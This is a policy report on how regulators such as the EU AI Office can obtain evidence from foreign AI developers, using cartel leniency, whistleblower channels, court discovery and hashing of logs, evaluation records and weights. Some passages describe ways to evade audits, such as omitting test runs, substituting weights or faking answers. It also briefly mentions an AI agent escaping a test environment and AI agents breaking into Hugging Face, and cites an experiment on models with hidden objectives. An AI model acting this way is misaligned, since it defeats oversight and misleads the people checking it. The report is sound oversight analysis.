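A regulator doesn't need an order or a treaty if someone who has the evidence decides to hand it over. In cartel cases, this is often a cartel member seeking leniency, which gives it immunity or a lower penalty for reporting the cartel and supplying evidence. The company can fetch the minutes from its own head office and send its own managers to testify, so the limits on the regulator's powers abroad matter much less.

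The US Justice Department has offered leniency since 1978, but the first version attracted few companies and exposed no international cartels, according to the department's *Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through Effective Leniency Program*. Prosecutors could still refuse immunity to a company that confessed. In August 1993 the department made immunity automatic for the first company to report a cartel before an investigation had begun. It also made immunity possible for a company that came forward later, and extended the automatic protection to directors and employees who cooperated.

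### The race to confess

Suppose two foreign firms, A and B, have illegally fixed prices in the United States, and each faces a $100 million fine if the antitrust authority proves it. Because the records are abroad, the authority has only a 10 per cent chance of proving the case on its own, so each firm's expected fine is $10 million. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would be certain to pay $100 million, so both stay silent.

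Now suppose the first firm to confess pays nothing and the other pays in full. If both decide to confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each firm's expected fine is $50 million.

| Expected fines | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A $10m, B $10m | A $100m, B nothing |
| A confesses | A nothing, B $100m | A $50m, B $50m |

Whatever B does, A pays less by confessing, and the same is true for B. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Real cartels last for years because they make money for their members. The table leaves out those profits, and without them every cartel should collapse at once.

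Suppose each firm expects another $30 million in profit if both stay silent. Mutual silence is then worth $20 million to A after subtracting the expected fine. If B confesses with probability *p*, silence is worth 20(1 − *p*) − 100*p* to A, in millions of dollars, and confessing is worth −50*p*. A does better by confessing if *p* is above two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent.

If the authority opens an investigation and its own chance of proving the case rises to 25 per cent, mutual silence is worth only $5 million and the threshold drops to about 9 per cent. A firm that trusted its partner before the investigation may now rush to confess. Leniency therefore works best when the authority can also find some evidence without it.

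### The vitamins cartel

Spratling (1999), then a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, reported in *Negotiating the Waters of International Cartel Prosecutions* that leniency applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month soon after the 1993 reform, and later to about two a month. The fines the division obtained also rose, from an average of about $27 million a year around 1991 to more than $280 million in 2001, according to the Department of Justice. Well over 90 per cent of the $2 billion the division collected in five years came from cases against international cartels.

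Leniency was not the only cause. In 1990 Congress had raised the maximum corporate fine from $1 million to $10 million, and courts could impose larger fines if the gains or losses were large. One of the biggest early cases, against makers of the animal feed additive lysine, began with an executive who secretly recorded cartel meetings for the FBI.

The vitamins case is better evidence for leniency because the department had already tried questioning those involved. In 1997 Kuno Sommer, a marketing director at the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, lied to investigators about the cartel. The manufacturers had been fixing vitamin prices and dividing up the market since January 1990, and they continued until February 1999.

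The French company Rhône-Poulenc then cooperated under the leniency programme. On 20 May 1999 Roche agreed to plead guilty and pay $500 million, and the German company BASF agreed to pay $225 million. The Department of Justice's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF Agree to Pay Record Criminal Fines* (1999) quotes Spratling as saying that Rhône-Poulenc gave the division the information it needed to crack the cartel. He had an interest in praising his own programme, and the announcement also credits information from others. Even so, two large foreign companies chose not to contest the charges after another cartel member had cooperated.

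A company that qualifies for leniency avoids a criminal conviction and criminal fines, as the Department of Justice's *The U.S. Model of Negotiated Plea Agreements* (2006) explains. Roche and BASF were too late to qualify, but they cooperated as part of their guilty pleas.

### What a guilty plea obliges a company to bring

The Department of Justice's *Model Annotated Corporate Plea Agreement* (2022) addresses several obstacles that defeat ordinary information orders. A foreign company can waive its right to refuse service of the summons and to dispute the court's jurisdiction. It must produce all non-privileged documents in its possession or control that prosecutors request, "wherever located". The agreement can also bind related companies, so a subsidiary can't withhold files on the grounds that its parent has them. Prosecutors can also require English translations.

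Spratling explained that prosecutors generally asked companies to produce documents from abroad voluntarily, even when they had issued a grand jury subpoena. Voluntary production spares a court from weighing two countries' interests. But a plea agreement cannot lift a blocking statute in the company's home country.

The company must also use its "best efforts" to make current and former employees available for interviews and testimony, at its own expense. In 1999, Spratling said this could include firing an employee who refused to travel, depending on local employment law. If the company's cooperation was worth little without certain executives, the agreement could name them, and the government could cancel the agreement if one of them lied or refused to cooperate. Under the current model, a company that breaks its promises can face prosecution for any federal crime the government knows about,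 including the original cartel.

Foreign employees have a reason to stay away, since they may have committed the crime too. The government can therefore promise in the agreement not to prosecute named individuals for the cartel if they cooperate fully. It can also offer safe passage to those who come to testify, promising not to arrest or detain them over the cartel, serve them with legal papers or stop them from leaving.

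Safe passage does not cover perjury, obstruction of justice or contempt connected with the testimony. Early versions had no such exceptions, so defence lawyers could tell a jury that a foreign witness was free to lie and then fly home. The division also removed a clause that gave five days' notice before it acted against individuals, because the notice looked like time to "get out of town".

Executives who pleaded guilty themselves also risked being barred from the United States for at least 15 years. From 1996 the immigration service could promise in advance to let a cooperating executive keep visiting. By March 1999 it had not rejected any of the division's requests for such promises.

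Other governments may gain little from this cooperation. Spratling said the division would not give a leniency applicant's evidence to foreign authorities unless the applicant agreed, because otherwise applications about international cartels would "dry up". The division refused to make the same promise to companies that pleaded guilty.

### Witnesses who do not come

An executive who ignores American prosecutors may be safe at home but has to be careful about travelling, which can be a strong reason to cooperate for people who run international businesses. Sommer returned to face a court in Dallas and accepted four months in prison and a $100,000 fine. Spratling also described two Canadians who accepted prison in a case about plastic dinnerware. They had business in the United States, and Canada's extradition treaty covered antitrust crimes.

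Ian Norris, the former chief executive of the British company Morgan Crucible, fought extradition instead. American prosecutors accused him of fixing the prices of carbon products used in electrical equipment and of obstructing the investigation. In 2008 the House of Lords refused to extradite him for price-fixing because it had not been a crime in England at the time. In *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2010), the UK Supreme Court allowed his extradition on the obstruction charges, despite his age, his poor health and his wife's illness.

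The Department of Justice's *Former CEO of the Morgan Crucible Co. Sentenced to Serve 18 Months* reports that Norris and his subordinates wrote a false script for employees of Morgan and a competitor to follow when investigators questioned them, and set up a "document destruction task force". A jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice, and he received 18 months in prison and a $25,000 fine. Extraditing him had taken seven years of litigation, according to McDermott's *First Successful Extradition of Foreign National for Price-Fixing Violation*.

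Romano Pisciotti, an Italian, was the first person the United States extradited on an antitrust charge after a contested case. He had worked for a maker of marine hose, which transfers oil between tankers and storage facilities. A grand jury indicted him in August 2010, but the indictment remained secret, so he may not have known that he risked arrest by travelling. German police arrested him in June 2013 while he was passing through Germany on business, according to Pillsbury's *Expansion of Antitrust Enforcement Continues with Extradition*.

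The Department of Justice's *First Ever Extradition on Antitrust Charge* confirms that Germany sent Pisciotti to Florida in April 2014 to face a charge of rigging bids, fixing prices and dividing the market. He pleaded guilty and received a two-year sentence. Bid-rigging is also a crime in Germany, so he could not use the defence that had protected Norris. He was also not a German citizen, and Germany does not extradite its own citizens to the United States.

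An AI engineer who stays in Hangzhou has much less to fear from the AI Office, because the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine model providers but not imprison their staff, and China does not extradite its own citizens. The Norris case suggests that destroying safety records could lead to extradition even where the underlying breach could not. But Norris's obstruction charge depended on a criminal investigation, which the AI Office cannot open.

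### Why fewer companies confess

Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). The pandemic explains part of this, since authorities could not easily inspect offices, so companies had less reason to fear discovery. But applications were already falling before 2020. They recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, according to the OECD (2025), before dropping by a fifth in 2024.

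One possible cause is the cost of private lawsuits. Rhône-Poulenc escaped a criminal fine but still had to pay damages. California Healthline's *Vitamin Cartel* reports that seven manufacturers settled with their customers for more than $1.1 billion, of which Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc would pay about $900 million.

Suppose the two firms in the earlier example would each also owe $40 million in damages if anyone proved the cartel existed. Confessing would make those damages certain, while staying silent would leave a good chance of avoiding them. With the original 10 per cent chance of detection, A should now confess only if it thinks there is at least a 53 per cent chance that B will, up from 29 per cent.

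Legislators have tried to reduce this problem. Since 2004, a leniency applicant in the United States that helps the victims sue has usually owed only the actual loss on its own sales, instead of three times the loss the whole cartel caused. EU law also limits the damages an immune company owes to other cartel members' customers.

The evidence that lawsuits caused the fall in leniency applications is mixed. Competition Policy International (2022) notes that applications fell faster in several places that had recently introduced private damages claims, but they also fell sharply in the United States, where such claims are much older. The OECD lists other possible causes, including that deterrence has reduced the number of cartels. It also suggests that authorities may have relied too heavily on leniency and investigated too little themselves, which would give companies less reason to confess.

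A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* reports that leniency started all three of the UK's cartel cases in 2025 and two of the European Commission's three. The company that reported a cartel in car batteries avoided a fine of about $1.13 billion.

### A developer usually has no accomplice

Most AI safety breaches have a single offender. If a developer hides an alarming test result, no rival took part, so no rival can try to confess first. Immunity would also serve the public poorly, because a regulator that gave it to the only offender would have nobody left to punish, whereas the authority in a cartel case gives up one fine to obtain several others. A reduced fine would make more sense, but the AI Act has no leniency programme for model providers.

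Leniency could still work much as it does against cartels if a developer and a testing company agreed to falsify results, or if several developers agreed to hide the same weakness in their models.

Even a lone developer may worry that its staff will report it. Suppose it faces a €100 million fine for hiding a test and would lose €60 million in sales if the regulator restricted the model. If the regulator waives the fine in return for a confession, confessing costs €60 million, while being discovered costs €160 million in fines and lost sales. Confessing therefore costs less on average if the chance of discovery is above 37.5 per cent. If ten employees know about the test and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it with usable proof, the chance that at least one will is about 40 per cent.

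Under a new American antitrust programme, a whistleblower can receive up to 30 per cent of a fine above $1 million, and the first award, of $1 million, came in January 2026, according to JD Supra. Fear that an employee will report first may also push companies to apply for leniency. The AI Office does not offer rewards.

### Evidence held by evaluators, cloud companies and customers

An outside evaluator that tested a model before release may have the questions, answers and scores, as well as the email it used to send them to the developer. These records could prove what the developer knew and when.

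A cloud company's billing records could help check the developer's figure for training computation, though the developer may also have used the rented chips for failed runs or other models. The cloud company may also physically store the weights, but encryption and its contract with the developer could prevent it from opening them.

Customers are more likely to know about failures after release. The AI Office accepts complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* states that they cannot complain anonymously. A company whose product depends on the model may be reluctant to accuse its supplier openly.

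All three may have signed confidentiality agreements, which the AI Office would struggle to override. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information from the model's provider, but does not mention the provider's suppliers or customers. In antitrust cases, the Commission can demand information from any company, including one it does not suspect. A similar power in AI law would be especially useful when the developer is in China and the evaluator is in Berlin, because China's Data Security Law would not normally cover the evaluator's own copy.

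Employees of these companies may also want to come forward. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend protecting outside evaluators and their staff from retaliation. They also warn that safety researchers can lose protection because finding problems is their job, so employers can argue that a report of danger was ordinary work.

### Whistleblower channels

The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a model provider can report in any EU language, upload documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it.

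Three staff members receive the reports sent through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with others, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, had some input into the channel's policies. It called the confidentiality rules promising but could not verify how they worked in practice.

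Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from dismissal and other retaliation, though artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that some member states may be late in applying this protection. People outside the EU can also use the EU's reporting tool, but AIWI says the directive protects only those whose contracts come under EU law.

California's SB 53 imposes reporting duties on developers and protects some of their employees as whistleblowers. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic danger even if the developer has not broken any law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that these protections apply only to employment contracts under California law, so an engineer in the same company's London office might not have them.

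The law also restricts who can receive the report. The text on FindLaw lists California's Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to address the problem, but it does not mention foreign regulators. A safety researcher in San Francisco who sent an alarming test result to a regulator in Brussels would be outside this provision, though some other law might help. AIWI suggests that American securities law could protect an employee whose information shows that the company seriously misled its shareholders.

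Insiders in this industry can lose a lot of money if their employer retaliates. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity. In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign sweeping promises not to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. SB 53 now bans contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects.

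### Prosecution at home

Neither the EU's rules nor California's can protect a worker in another country from prosecution there. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive forbids dismissal and shields people from liability for disclosing information they reasonably thought necessary to reveal a breach, but it binds only EU member states. Ganz and Koch recommend adding immunity from criminal and civil liability to American whistleblower laws, but that immunity would bind only American courts.

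A Chinese engineer who uploaded test results to the AI Office's tool could go to prison if Chinese authorities decided that the file contained state secrets. An American engineer could also be at risk, because federal immunity from trade secret charges covers people who confidentially report a suspected crime or other breach to American officials or a lawyer, but not those who report to foreign officials.

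These workers' main protection is anonymity. The AI Office can keep a name secret, but the developer may be able to work it out, because companies often record who opens or copies a sensitive file, and the best evidence is usually in files that few people can open. Describing a document from memory is less risky for an engineer than uploading it.

Even a description of a document would help the AI Office, because the office could then ask the developer for the document under Article 91. The developer would find it hard to deny having a report that the office could identify by date and subject. But if only six people had access to the report, the developer would infer from such a precise request that one of them had probably talked. The office could instead ask for all the test reports from that month, though the developer could more easily challenge a broader request.

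## How logs, evaluation records and weights differ from paper documents

An official can read the minutes of a cartel meeting the day they arrive, but may need special software, a large computer or expert help to make sense of training logs, evaluation records and model weights. The developer's staff can also alter a digital file without leaving a visible mark. However, a regulator can check many of these files by experiment, which it cannot do with minutes.

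### Training logs

A training log is mostly a table of numbers, and the software adds rows as training proceeds. Other files record the run's settings and list its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training so that engineers can resume after a crash.

The main training log is small. A log with 500,000 rows of 100 numbers each, at eight bytes a number, takes up 400 megabytes. Readings from individual chips take up far more space. If 10,000 chips each report 20 readings every ten seconds for 30 days, the total is about 415 gigabytes. A company has an obvious reason to delete such bulky data after the run, although it is the best evidence of how heavily the chips were used. The EU AI Act's ten-year retention rule for technical documentation does not cover raw logs.

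Developers keep these files in their own storage or with an outside firm that supplies tracking software. That firm may hold a copy outside the developer's home country. Usually only the teams that train the model and run the computers can open all the files.

The log can prove when training ended, as well as how much computation it used. If training continued after the safety tests, the developer released a different version from the one it tested.

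A developer that wanted to appear below the EU's computation threshold could edit the totals, but leaving out a whole run would be simpler. Developers often train a model in stages, and the log of the last stage can look complete on its own. The regulator can check whether the number of chips, their speed and the running time add up to the reported total, and whether the electricity bills are consistent with it. The regulator can also start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. A match would be strong evidence, but the test requires the developer's code, training data and many of the same chips, so the regulator would probably have to run it on the developer's own machines.

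An expert could read the log where it is stored and take away only the total computation and a few dates, so none of the underlying data would have to cross a border.

### Evaluation records

The most important evaluation records are the transcripts, which show everything the model wrote and every tool it used during a test. Ten thousand attempts of 50,000 tokens each come to about 2 gigabytes of text. That is easy to send, but one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 25,000 hours to get through it, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A regulator would have to read a sample or use another AI model to search for the passages that matter.

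The testing team normally holds the transcripts, while arguments about what the transcripts mean are scattered across chat messages, slides and emails. Companies may delete chat messages after a few months, so evidence of who knew about a bad result can disappear before the record of the result does.

The easiest way to falsify these records is to omit some of them. A team that ran a test five times could file only the most reassuring run. The regulator should ask for a list of all test runs, with the date and model version of each, before it chooses which transcripts to read. Tests use computing time, so the developer's scheduling or billing records may reveal a run missing from the list.

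If the developer still has the version it tested, the regulator can repeat the test. Suppose the developer recorded 12 successes in 100 attempts at hacking tasks, and the regulator gets 25 in 100 new attempts. If the true success rate were 12 per cent, the chance of getting at least 25 successes would be less than one in a thousand. The gap would not prove fraud, because the two tests may have used different tools or settings.

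### Weights

The size of a model's weights is no obstacle to handing them over. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can send it in about 4.4 hours.

Running the model is more difficult. The weights normally have to fit into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models run on. To load the weights, a regulator would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 11 with 192 gigabytes each. Processing questions would require more. Rounding each weight to one byte would halve the memory required, but the rounded model might behave slightly differently, and the developer could then argue that the regulator had tested a different model. Renting the chips would avoid the cost of buying them but would put the weights on another company's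 machines.

Security is the larger problem, because a thief could also copy the file in 4.4 hours. A regulator that held the weights of several leading developers would be a more attractive target than any one developer. The regulator would need protection as strict as a careful developer's before it could reasonably ask for a copy.

Weights show how large a model is and, when someone runs it, what it can do. They contain no reliable record of when the developer trained or tested it. A developer could hand over the wrong weights, such as those of an earlier, weaker version or of a version with extra training to refuse dangerous questions. It may also have deleted the version it tested, especially if that version never went on sale.

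### Checking that a file is genuine

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-page memo or 2 terabytes of weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

A developer could send the regulator hashes of its test records on the day it releases a model, while keeping the records themselves in its home country. If the regulator gets access to the records two years later, it can recalculate the hashes. A match shows that nobody has changed the files since the release. For a very short record, such as a single score, the developer should add random characters before calculating the hash, because otherwise an outsider could hash every possible score until one matched.

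A hash cannot show that a file was accurate or complete when the hash was calculated. If the developer had already removed alarming results, the hash would still match the edited file. A hash also does not measure how much two files differ. Their hashes will differ whether an engineer has saved the same weights in another format or the company has retrained the model to hide a capability.

The hash of a file also does not prove that customers are using that file. An inspector could check this by picking some of the machines that serve customers, without notice, and calculating the hash on them. Some newer chips can produce a signed report of the software they have loaded. A regulator could verify this report from abroad, but the developer would have to set up its system to produce it, and the regulator would have to trust the chip's maker.

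Another method is to ask the public service and the copy under examination the same questions and compare the answers. A model's output is partly random, so this takes many questions. The comparison is quicker if the regulator can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Even then, a filter or hidden instructions in the public version could explain some of the differences.

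Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested a related form of cheating in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two categories, and simulated a developer that sometimes reported a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. A second network had to detect the swaps. Access to the classifiers' internal calculations was decisive, particularly access to the early stages, which are closest to the input. For measuring whether the classifiers treated two groups differently, more queries and computing power mattered more than internal access.

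These classifiers were tiny compared with a chatbot, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method would work on one. But it suggests that more queries can make up for a regulator's limited access in some investigations and not in others. If the regulator suspects the developer of faking answers, more queries may just produce more fake answers.

The EU's rules on AI proceedings require anyone sending documents digitally to sign them electronically. The signature shows who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether a test report was true when it was signed. The European Commission can also treat an unusable file as never received, after giving the sender a chance to fix it, so a developer cannot rely on a corrupted file to meet a deadline.

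### Open weights and missing records

When a developer publishes its weights, a regulator can download them without asking the developer. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users can independently evaluate models such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek because their makers have published at least part of the technical details. A regulator can do the same, and can retrain a copy to test how easily a criminal could remove its safeguards.

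The file also shows the number of parameters, but not how many tokens the developer used in training. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion parameters reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth of them, it would need about 42 trillion tokens. The training log would show whether the model reached the threshold, but the log is still abroad.

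Only the evaluation records and the messages about them can show what the developer knew before release. Investigators also need records to reconstruct a past event, such as an agent's escape from a test environment, because using a model does not change its weights, which therefore contain no trace of what it did.

A reassuring test result is also limited evidence, because the testers may have missed the question or tool that would have revealed the danger. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only send questions through an API did not. An open model gives the regulator the weights but usually not the training data, so the regulator usually has more access than the second team but less than the first.

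### Google's search data

Competition authorities have already handled evidence on this scale. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. According to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the evidence included 5.2 terabytes of search results from about 1.7 billion queries. That is more than two and a half times the size of a trillion-parameter model.

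Officials combined these records with experiments on how a result's position affects the number of clicks. An AI regulator could similarly use records to establish what a developer did and run its own tests to establish how dangerous the model is. But search results are easier to handle than weights. Each result can be read by itself, the data takes up only about 3 kilobytes per query, and someone who stole it could not use it to run Google's search engine.

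### Source-code rooms

American courts have long dealt with secret software by letting the other side's experts read the source code in a locked room. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. Their lawyers agreed to a similar arrangement for inspecting the training data. One clause of that agreement calls the computers used for the inspection "Source Code Computers", which suggests that the lawyers adapted an older agreement.

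The *Stipulation and Order re* (2024), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, let the newspapers' experts search the data in OpenAI's San Francisco offices or another secure place. They used a secured laptop connected to a separate computer that held the data. Phones, cameras and storage devices had to stay outside. The experts could record statistics, such as the number of matches for an article, but could not copy the data into their notes. OpenAI could watch them from outside the room, but only to prevent copying. If the experts asked for a printout of a limited portion, OpenAI had seven business days to supply it or object, and a judge could settle the dispute. Microsoft accepted a secure room and laptop for its own data in the *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025).

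These terms would suit a safety regulator well, because it could count test runs or check a computation total without taking any files away. But the company still controls the room and the computers. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They also said that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, shut down searches that were still running and later erased the programs and results on one of their machines.

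OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that the company defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent providing evidence. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the sanctions motion. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on their copyright claims.

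### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The newspapers also wanted users' conversations with ChatGPT, to see how often it reproduced their articles. The conversations are records of a model's use rather than its development, but they resemble evaluation transcripts in form, volume and sensitivity.

The first problem was deletion. According to the newspapers' motion, OpenAI keeps conversations in a searchable form for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them. In May 2025, the magistrate judge's *Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the continuing duty that October. If a regulator's first letter takes two months to arrive, a company with a similar 30-day cycle might no longer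 have the relevant logs in usable form.

The newspapers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI (2025) then objected to handing over conversations it described as private. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the district court upheld the magistrate judge's order to produce them. The magistrate judge had found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the newspapers could use the material.

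OpenAI had delivered the sample in December with 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. According to the newspapers' motion, OpenAI had used an AI tool to make them, and the judge called the result "unusable". OpenAI sent a version with fewer redactions in January. An AI regulator should expect the same difficulty with transcripts of models being tested on weapons questions, since a developer could delete so much dangerous detail that nobody could tell whether the model's answer would have worked.

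The parties also disputed whether OpenAI could search its own data. The newspapers allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it had no tool for searching it, when it had already built one and held 78 million conversations with the identifying details removed. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce those conversations and 10 million others. All 88 million date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her finding that OpenAI's witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" to testify about such matters.

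Whatever the court decides about OpenAI's conduct, outsiders struggle to judge a developer's claim that a search is impossible. To test OpenAI's claim, the newspapers needed two years of litigation and a judge who could order the witness to testify again. A regulator would have less power over an offshore developer's witness, so it should ask early for a list of the developer's datasets and search tools, and for a named engineer who can answer questions about them.

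### Ways to examine the evidence

A regulator has options between receiving a copy of everything and receiving nothing, and the main ones differ in what they reveal and which legal obstacle they avoid.

| Method | What the regulator can learn | Obstacle it avoids | Obstacle that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing over an API | What the model can do now | Exporting the weights | It reveals nothing about past tests, and a home government can forbid staff to help |
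| Supervised terminal | The logs, records and weights that the developer makes available on a remote screen | Sending copies of files | Showing data to someone abroad may need approval |
| On-site examination abroad, with consent | The original files and the machines that run the model | The ban on officials acting in another state, and most rules on moving files | The other government can refuse or set conditions |
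| Independent expert | Answers to particular questions about the files | Giving officials the files themselves | The expert's report may itself count as forbidden information |
| Deposit at home before release | The records as they stood at release | Asking for evidence across a border during an investigation | Export rules apply when the developer makes the deposit |

API testing is the easiest kind of access to arrange, and the AI Office can ask for a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that questions and answers alone do not allow high confidence in the results. Outside testers also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seeing the probabilities the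 model assigns to possible words makes tests more precise and can let an outsider work out details such as the model's size. A developer may consider that a leak, but a regulator could use it to check a reported parameter count.

With a supervised terminal, the regulator's experts would sit in Brussels and search files on a computer in California while the developer's staff watched. The room at OpenAI already worked this way over a short distance, because the data were on a different computer from the laptop. The developer could still leave files off the system, so the experts would need a list of what should be there, preferably with hashes the developer supplied before the dispute began.

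On-site examination is better for checking which weights a developer is actually using, because the inspector can go to the machines. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely manage the security risks with review rooms, escorts and visitor screening. But the value of an inspection depends heavily on its terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. A regulator that accepted such terms would have little chance of finding a breach it did not already suspect.

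An independent expert could be a citizen of the developer's own country, with clearance to read the most sensitive answers. The expert would tell the regulator, for example, whether a transcript contained a workable method for making a weapon, without repeating the method. When the AI Office appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible because the regulator may be unable to check the expert's conclusions against the original files.

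Voluntary audits are a poor substitute for compelled disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outside assessors still have very limited access to developers' source code, training data and internal evaluation results. Auditors may therefore describe a model's behaviour accurately but learn little about what the company already knew.

Requiring developers to deposit records before release would solve the most problems, but it would need a new legal duty. A stronger AI Act could require the authorised representative to hold the full test records and the main training log in addition to what it already holds. These records are cheap to store and would be much less dangerous than the weights if leaked. For the weights and the most hazardous transcripts, the developer could deposit only hashes and preserve the originals for the regulator to examine on the developer's premises. The deposit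 would not cover incidents after release, and a dishonest developer could still leave out a test.

Mathematical methods may eventually reduce the need to trust either side. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, could show that a test result came from a particular set of weights without revealing those weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can use them reliably on large models.

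### Does remote access count as an export?

Access to a file may be illegal even if the file stays in its home country. This depends on whether the law restricts moving the file, revealing its contents or helping the foreign authority.

A rule against sending weights abroad would probably allow API testing, because only the model's answers cross the border. Access through a supervised terminal is less certain to be allowed. In its guidance on data exports, the Cyberspace Administration of China treats data stored on a Chinese server as exported if someone abroad can view or download them. Displaying a log on a screen in Brussels could therefore count as an export even if nobody saved a copy.

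American export rules generally treat a foreign national's inspection of controlled technology in California as an export to that person's country. European officials therefore could not avoid the rules by travelling there to read a transcript that contained controlled information about weapons, though an American expert could read it. The rules exempt certain unclassified files that stay encrypted from end to end, so a developer might be able to deposit an encrypted copy in Europe and keep the key at home. The export would then occur only when the developer released the key.

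Blocking statutes are the hardest to avoid by technical means because they mainly restrict who can receive the information. China's Data Security Law makes no exception for foreign officials who read the data in Hangzhou, and the French ban covers evidence in any form, including spoken answers. An order under Decree 835 can forbid any help with an investigation.

The regulator will therefore often need the home government's permission whichever method it uses, though that government may agree more readily to a supervised visit than to the export of a copy.

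## What happens when the evidence never arrives

If a developer refuses the AI Office's request for a test report and the developer's government will not help, the office is left with penalties, inferences from the refusal, and the threat of closing the European market. Competition and trade authorities have used all three against foreign companies, but the AI Act provides for only some of them.

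### Fines for refusing

Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for withholding information it was ordered to supply, or for giving a misleading answer. The cap for the antitrust infringement is 10 per cent. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks fines of up to €100 million for the refusal and €1 billion for the infringement.

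Actual fines can be much lower. In June 2024 the Commission fined the American company International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection. The fine was about 0.15 per cent of the company's turnover, after a reduction for cooperating once officials noticed the deletion. The company had a French subsidiary that the Commission could reach. Temu, which faces a pending obstruction charge, also has a European office.

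The AI Act is stricter about refusal. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single cap on fines of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap applies if a developer breaks the rules on models, withholds or falsifies information, denies access to a model or ignores an order to restrict it. For the developer with €10 billion in turnover, the cap is €300 million.

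Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such cap. The figure matches Article 99(5), which covers false or incomplete information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify some high-risk systems, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows. Article 91 also supports the higher cap, because it requires each request to a model provider to state the fines in Article 101, according to the text from Mishcon de Reya.

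The Commission has to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. This is easy if the developer ignored a letter. A developer whose ministry had forbidden it to answer could contest the finding more easily, especially if it had promptly applied for permission. There may also be no breach to hide yet, because developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

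### Daily penalties

A one-off fine does not grow if the company keeps refusing, so EU antitrust law also allows the Commission to charge up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the €10 billion company, that is up to about €1.4 million a day, or €500 million a year. The Chinese banks that defied an American court faced penalties of $50,000 a day.

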